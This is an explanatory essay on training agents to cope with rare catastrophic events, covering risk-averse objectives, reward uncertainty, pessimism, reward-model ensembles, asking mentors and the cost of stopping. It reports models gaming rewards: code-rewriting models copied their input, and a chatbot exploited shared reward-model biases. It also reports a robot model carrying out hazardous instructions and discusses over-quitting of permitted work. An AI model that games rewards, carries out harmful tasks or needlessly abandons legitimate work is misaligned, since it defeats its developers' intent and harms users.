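Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the method estimates it from the returns seen so far and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum. In a harder version of the maze, all six training runs with the cap found the safe path, compared with two of six using an improved version of the standard method. Performance depends heavily on the chosen minimum. In the mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because the agent settled on the short path before exploring the long one.

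These experiments used the worst 5% or 20% of runs. Capping makes better use of the good runs, but a robot in training would still see accidents as rarely as before.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst runs

At the 0.1% level, a batch of 1,000 runs contributes a single run to the estimate of CVaR. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, estimate it from many more runs by fitting a curve to the bad ones and extending it, the technique from extreme value theory that testers use to extrapolate from near misses. Their method, POTPG, measures costs instead of payoffs. If the costs above a threshold $u$ follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$, the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ is

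$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{P(\text{cost} > u)}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose 1 run in 10 has a loss above 100 and the scale parameter is 50. The average loss in the worst 0.2% of runs is then about 971 if the shape parameter $\xi$ is 0.4, and it falls to about 346 as $\xi$ approaches zero.

To find the gradient, POTPG estimates this cost under the current policy, then changes one parameter at a time slightly and estimates the cost again with the same random numbers. It chooses the threshold $u$ automatically by testing how well the curve fits above each of 20 candidates. If no candidate gives a good fit, it uses a simple average of the worst runs instead.

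In the first experiment, the policy had one parameter, which set the scale of randomly generated costs. Each training step used 2,000 draws and targeted the worst 0.2%, so a simple average used only four of them. POTPG approached the correct parameter faster, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. The test favoured POTPG because the costs came from the same family of curves that it fits.

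The second, more realistic experiment simulated a bank that had sold an option on a share and could buy other options, which were expensive, to offset its risk. The policy had to choose what fraction of one type of risk to offset so as to minimise losses in the worst 0.1% of cases. The best fraction was about 0.60, based on a million simulations at each of several settings. POTPG came closer to this than the simple average did, especially with only 1,000 simulated price paths per step. Neither method settled on the correct value, and Davar and colleagues explain that both are biased in finite samples.

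POTPG suits only policies with a few parameters. A network with a million parameters would need a million extra batches for every training step. The method also wouldn't help the delivery robot, whose ordinary runs all score exactly +1 and contain no information about a loss of 5,000.

### Cautious training for language models

Some developers train a chatbot for helpfulness while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. Very safe replies can then offset very harmful ones in the average. If a safe reply scores −10 for harm and a harmful one scores +500, a chatbot that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time averages −4.9, which stays below a limit of zero.

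*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses CVaR instead. Like CeSoR, its method trains on whole batches at first and gradually narrows to the worst-scoring texts. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, its continuations had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary training and −2.61 before either kind of training. The method also reduced toxicity on two other data sets. The main drawback was slightly less natural language. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts good human text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

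The tail in that test consists of difficult prompts, not rare replies. The results show that the model handles hostile openings better on average, but not how often it writes something terrible in reply to an ordinary one.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the possible replies to each prompt, and let the user choose the level after training. They use another formula for CVaR,

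$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the shortcut at the 1% level, the best $\eta$ is 1, which gives 1 − 100 × 0.001 × 5,001 = −499.1, the same value as before. A second network learns $\eta$ for each prompt and level, so training doesn't have to sort replies and discard the better ones.

In the main experiments, a 70-million-parameter model was trained at levels from 10% to 90%, but not at 20%. On a safety test at the 20% level, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level and 5.57 for one trained for the 90% level. The scores came from the same kind of learned model that guided the training, but a separate language model acting as judge gave broadly similar results.

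A level of 10% is still much too high to isolate rare replies, since it makes a reply that occurs once in 1,000 attempts count at most ten times as much as under the plain average. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that no method for choosing the level is generally accepted. Regulators sometimes set it, and analysts often try several values. If the level is adjustable, someone could misuse it by selecting a high level to make the model less cautious, so the researchers recommend that developers restrict the range in medicine, law and emergencies.

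### Learning more from rare successes

Training can also give extra weight to the best outcomes. Ramasubramanian and colleagues do this with tail-likelihood reinforcement learning (TailRL), which suits models whose users keep the best of several attempts. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes an earlier method by Petersen and others that trains only on runs whose reward exceeds a chosen quantile, a cut-off TailRL doesn't need.

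Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that an attempt scores above $\tau$. The ordinary average reward equals the area under $p(\tau)$. TailRL takes the logarithm first:

$$J = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Under $J$, raising a probability from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising one from 40% to 80%. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that the gradient of $J$ combines the gradients for keeping the best of 1, 2, 3 and more attempts, weighting the one for $k$ attempts by $1/k$. A developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how many attempts a user will make.

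The model makes a group of attempts, and the credit at each score threshold is split equally among the attempts that score above it. Suppose seven attempts score 0.1, one scores 1, and one unit of credit is spread evenly over the thresholds from 0 to 1. All eight attempts share the 0.1 units of credit at thresholds below 0.1, so each gets 0.0125. The best attempt also gets the other 0.9 units, for a total of 0.9125. It therefore counts 73 times as much as each of the others, compared with ten times if attempts were weighted by their scores.

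In one experiment, a small language model rewrote slow C++ programs. Its reward was the speed-up, or zero if the new program gave wrong results. Before training, 2.1% of its attempts were both correct and faster. With GRPO or RLOO, which both aim for a high average reward, the model learned to copy the input. It was correct more than 98% of the time, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, although a single attempt was less likely to be correct.

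TailRL also averaged a reward of 2.92 in training, while the other two methods stayed just below 1. Those two methods failed at their own objective, probably because a safe reward of 1 made the model stop trying the rewrites that could have scored higher. An agent makes the same mistake when it gives up on a route before seeing its rare gain.

In another test, models located buttons on a screen from written instructions. Models trained with TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but the TailRL models needed only four or eight attempts, depending on model size, to match the RLOO models' success rate with 1,024. On text mazes, TailRL's advantage was largest when the starting model seldom found a shortest path, and it almost disappeared when the starting model often did.

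TailRL would be a bad objective for the delivery robot, which can't undo an accident the way a programmer can discard a faulty rewrite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accident scores 0, the normal route 0.9998 and a quick delivery 1. The policy with the highest $J$ takes the shortcut in 20% of runs, because a robot that never takes it has no chance of exceeding the highest thresholds.

### When the data contain no accident

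If a robot has no recorded accidents, the shortcut has an observed failure rate of zero and scores +1 under CVaR at any level and under exponential utility with any $\beta$. TailRL has a similar problem with rare successes. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about 1 in 625 groups of 16 attempts contains a success to learn from.

Changing the objective also doesn't correct an error in the reward model's estimate of how severe an accident is. If the reward model scores the accident at −6, the shortcut's CVaR at the 1% level is +0.3, so the robot takes the shortcut.

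A worst-case objective can account for an accident that never happened in training, but only if the developer adds to $M$ an environment where it can happen. To do so, the developer must already know that the accident is possible and roughly how bad it would be.

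## Acting when an event was never in the data

Suppose the robot's log contains no accidents and its simulator has no ice. The developer then has no accidents to reweight or sample more often. The robot needs other information, such as a supervisor's advice or the fact that a situation is unlike anything in its data.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she rewards quick progress and penalises grass. In deployment the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought of. She set no penalty for it, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight in. The paper proposes that the robot treat the reward she wrote as evidence about the reward she intended.

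They describe each path $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how much grass it crosses, and a reward function by a list of weights on those features. If Alice wants the weights $w^*$, they assume that she writes down the weights $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

The average is over the paths that a robot following $\tilde w$ would take in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. So she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour where she tested them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$.

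No training path crosses lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on this formula. Alice's reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about that weight as it was before.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot cautious. Suppose a delivery robot assigns equal probability to crossing ice being worth −5,000, 0 or +5,000. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward values an icy shortcut at +1 and takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have their robot pick the path that does best under the least favourable plausible weights, which puts the icy shortcut at −4,999. They acknowledge that this robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A more realistic prior could make the worst-case rule unnecessary. If the robot assigned a 1 in 1,000 chance to an unfamiliar surface being worth −5,000 and otherwise treated it as harmless, the icy shortcut would have an expected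 value of −4.

The tests used small grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava in the easier versions, where it had a separate indicator for every terrain. In the harder versions, it had only 50 sensor readings per cell and no indicator for lava, but it did about as well when the designer's reward used those readings directly.

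All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

These results come from toy problems in which the researchers generated the faulty rewards themselves. The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly to infer the weights.

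Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually use this uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does something similar with demonstrations. It simulates how each feature would vary if the demonstrator did or didn't care about it, and uses the comparison to find features whose importance the demonstrations leave unclear. The robot then states its uncertainty, for example about how close it may come to a laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. This helps distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop from one whose demonstrations never went near it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when they compare outcomes. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so the robot couldn't ask about ice if nothing on the list corresponded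 to ice.

### Scoring by the lower end

Pessimism applies similar caution to value estimates. It is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record and can't collect more data. The agent scores each action by

$$Q^-(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value, $u$ measures the uncertainty of the estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice when an agent can still explore, which is to raise uncertain estimates so that the agent tries those actions and learns about them. Offline, the same optimism would make it choose actions that the data hardly support.

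*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the benefit with a choice among arms, each with an unknown average reward $R(a)$ and a lower bound $R^-(a)$. If $a^*$ is the best arm and the agent picks the arm $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound, then

$$R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*), \quad \text{so} \quad R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The agent's loss is therefore limited by how much it underestimates the best arm, even if the data on the other arms are poor. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that in one class of problems, no method can do substantially better with the same data. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), it is less clear whether pessimism beats optimism on every individual problem. Pessimism does better when the data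 often include good actions.

For the delivery robot, the rule of three supplies a lower bound. After $n$ clean runs, the accident's probability could still plausibly be $3/n$, so the lower end of the shortcut's value is about

$$1 - 5{,}001 \times \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean runs the lower bound is −14, and it becomes positive only after about 15,000. The robot is suitably cautious about an accident it has never seen, but only because someone told it that an accident could have a utility of −5,000. If its reward model scores the worst outcome at −6, the lower bound becomes positive after 22 clean runs.

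The penalty also needs a term for outcomes missing from the record. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes as too crude a simple penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and uses the observed standard deviation to make it less conservative. That makes sense for ordinary noise, but in a log without the rare event the payoffs don't vary at all, so a penalty based only on their spread would be zero.

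Pessimism also protects better against too little data than against unrepresentative data. Suppose a simulator without ice produces 10,000 accident-free runs on each route, and the robot considers an accident possible on both. The lower end of its value estimate is −0.5 for the shortcut and −1.5 for the normal route, so it takes the shortcut.

### When every model agrees on the wrong answer

Developers often estimate a neural network's uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tried this with reward models. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons. But when two with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of the same 16 answers,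 they picked different ones more than half the time.

Combining five reward models worked better than using one. On a summarisation task, choosing the best of several answers with a single reward model beat the original language model 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members didn't. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores. Using the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation instead usually made little difference.

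The table shows how these rules would score an icy shortcut with five reward models.

| Rule | Four models score +1, one scores −5,000 | All five score +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −999.2 | +1 |
| Median | +1 | +1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −2,999.6 | +1 |
| Minimum | −5,000 | +1 |

Every rule except the median rejects the shortcut if one model predicts the danger. If no model predicts it, there is no disagreement to penalise, so increasing $\lambda$ makes no difference.

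Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in an ensemble can share the same errors. A chatbot trained for helpfulness against an ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models favoured these habits, so combining their scores didn't prevent them. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. An event that was never in the data is likely to be in that region.

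### Asking for help

An agent that can't judge a situation can ask someone who can. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when this is enough to avoid irreparable harm. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. An action $y$ avoids catastrophe at that step with probability $\mu_t(x_t,y)$, which the agent never observes. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

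$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The aim is for the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks in an ever smaller share of steps.

They assume that advice carries over to similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action for input $x'$ on input $x$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's action for $x$ by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Even so, they prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks for advice in an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, where advice about one section is no help in the others. The agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

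The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and uses the answers to update the weights, which keeps mistakes infrequent. It also asks whenever its proposed action is unlike anything the mentor has done in a similar situation, which keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

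If $n$ numbers describe each input, regret shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows roughly like

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent running for a million steps asks questions in 10% of them when $n = 1$ and 72% when $n = 10$. With $n = 10$, the share falls to 10% only after $10^{42}$ steps. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't give a practical schedule for asking.

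In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where one wrong action can ruin everything that follows. The number of questions still grows almost as fast as the number of steps when $n$ is large, though they suggest that giving the agent some data at the start could considerably reduce the questions needed. They also note that a mentor may not be available and that their algorithm needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist.

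*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) shows one reason why detection is hard. A robot may enter a state it rarely encountered in training, such as a road covered in visible ice. Or the state may look familiar while the environment responds differently, as when a road that looks merely wet is slippery. Some detectors catch only one of these problems, so a robot that relies on one of them may miss the other problem and not ask for help.

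The theorem also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 130 metres in ten seconds, so it needs something safe to do while it waits. The guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor, so the Waymo in Austin that asked about a school bus and followed its mentor's wrong answer had no regret in this sense.

### Describing the danger

An engineer who knows the risk can give the robot that information. Given a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 5,000, the robot can value the shortcut at −4.001 before its first run. People also tend to give rare events more weight when they have read the odds.

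A stated probability can lose its effect if the robot combines it with its own experience. If the robot treats the engineer's figure like a record of 1,000 runs with one accident, then after about 4,000 clean runs its estimate falls below 1 in 5,001, low enough that it takes the shortcut. The chance of that many clean runs in a row is only about 2% on the real route, but 100% in a simulator without ice.

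A fixed prohibition, such as "never drive on ice", doesn't fade with experience and doesn't require an estimate of the event's probability. But it treats a frozen puddle like a frozen river, and the robot has to recognise ice to obey it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tests longer sets of written rules on dangerous situations generated from real scenes and hospital injury reports. The model controlling the robot did best with rules generated by a model, reaching an alignment rate of 84.3%. This was higher than with human-written rules or no rules, though it still got about one case in six wrong.

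Large pretrained models have been trained on text about many dangers that a robot has never encountered, so in principle they could give those dangers weight in its decisions without a specific warning. *HazardArena* (2026) tests whether this knowledge affects what a robot does. The researchers trained a model called π0, which turns images and written instructions into movements, to do safe tasks with a real robot arm. They then gave it hazardous instructions that required similar movements. It completed 39.6% of the hazardous tasks, almost as high a rate as the 46.0% for safe ones, so it had evidently not learned when to refuse.

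Adding examples of refusal to the training data reduced hazardous completions to 0.4%, while the success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same. This is a large effect, but developers can write refusal examples only for hazards they have thought of. A low completion rate also doesn't prove that the robot refused, because it may have started a dangerous task and then dropped something.

Written instructions can be enough for language models that act through software. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with banking, medical, home-security and other tools. The user's request always left out something important. One version of the prompt allowed the model to quit, and another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. A separate language model scored safety and helpfulness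 from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, told when to quit | Tasks quit when told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, and instructions about when to quit raised it by 0.40. The models could apparently recognise many of the dangers but didn't act on them until instructed to.

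Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average, but it rose slightly for most of the open models and fell for most of the proprietary ones. GPT-4o's fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The researchers chose every task for its risks, so the results don't show how often the models would needlessly quit ordinary work. An instruction to quit unless harm can be ruled out, if taken literally, would stop a delivery robot from ever leaving the depot, because any trip could cause harm.

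### What stopping is worth

All these methods need a fallback for when the agent rejects its usual action. The fallback is usually to stop or hand over to a person. These choices aren't always harmless, as the robotaxis that stopped on a freeway and a highway ramp show, but developers often treat them as if they were.

Suppose the robot is already on the shortcut when it notices something unfamiliar, and carrying on is worth −4.001. It can ask an operator for help, which costs $c = 1$ in delay. With probability $q$ the answer comes in time and avoids any further loss. Otherwise the robot has to stop where it is. Asking is then worth

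$$V(\text{ask}) = q\,V(\text{help}) + (1-q)\,V(\text{stop}) - c.$$

In a parking bay where stopping has a utility of −2, asking has an expected utility of at least −3, so the robot should ask even if the operator seldom answers. In a traffic lane where a stopped robot has a 1% chance of a collision with a utility of −5,000, stopping has an expected utility of −50, so the robot should ask only if more than 94% of answers come in time. If the developer had assigned stopping a utility of 0 everywhere, the robot would stop in the lane.

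The same problem can arise from a technical choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that compares paths under many plausible reward functions, which requires a reference point. If every reward function gives the starting position a value of 0, the robot is certain of the value of staying put, so it stays there when it is very unsure about everything else. Staying put is safe in a grid world but not on a freeway. Their robot performed best when the reference point was its typical behaviour in training, although they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

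Quitting a software task partway through can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through updating a patient's medication record may leave it more dangerous than either the old version or the new one. The agent's developer therefore has to assign a separate value to quitting at each stage.

Fallbacks are easier to study than the dangers that trigger them, because developers know the fallbacks in advance. Nobody can list every event that might make a car stop, but developers can simulate stops on ramps, in tunnels and at junctions, and measure how often other vehicles hit the car. The car can then use those estimates to stop before a tunnel instead of inside it.
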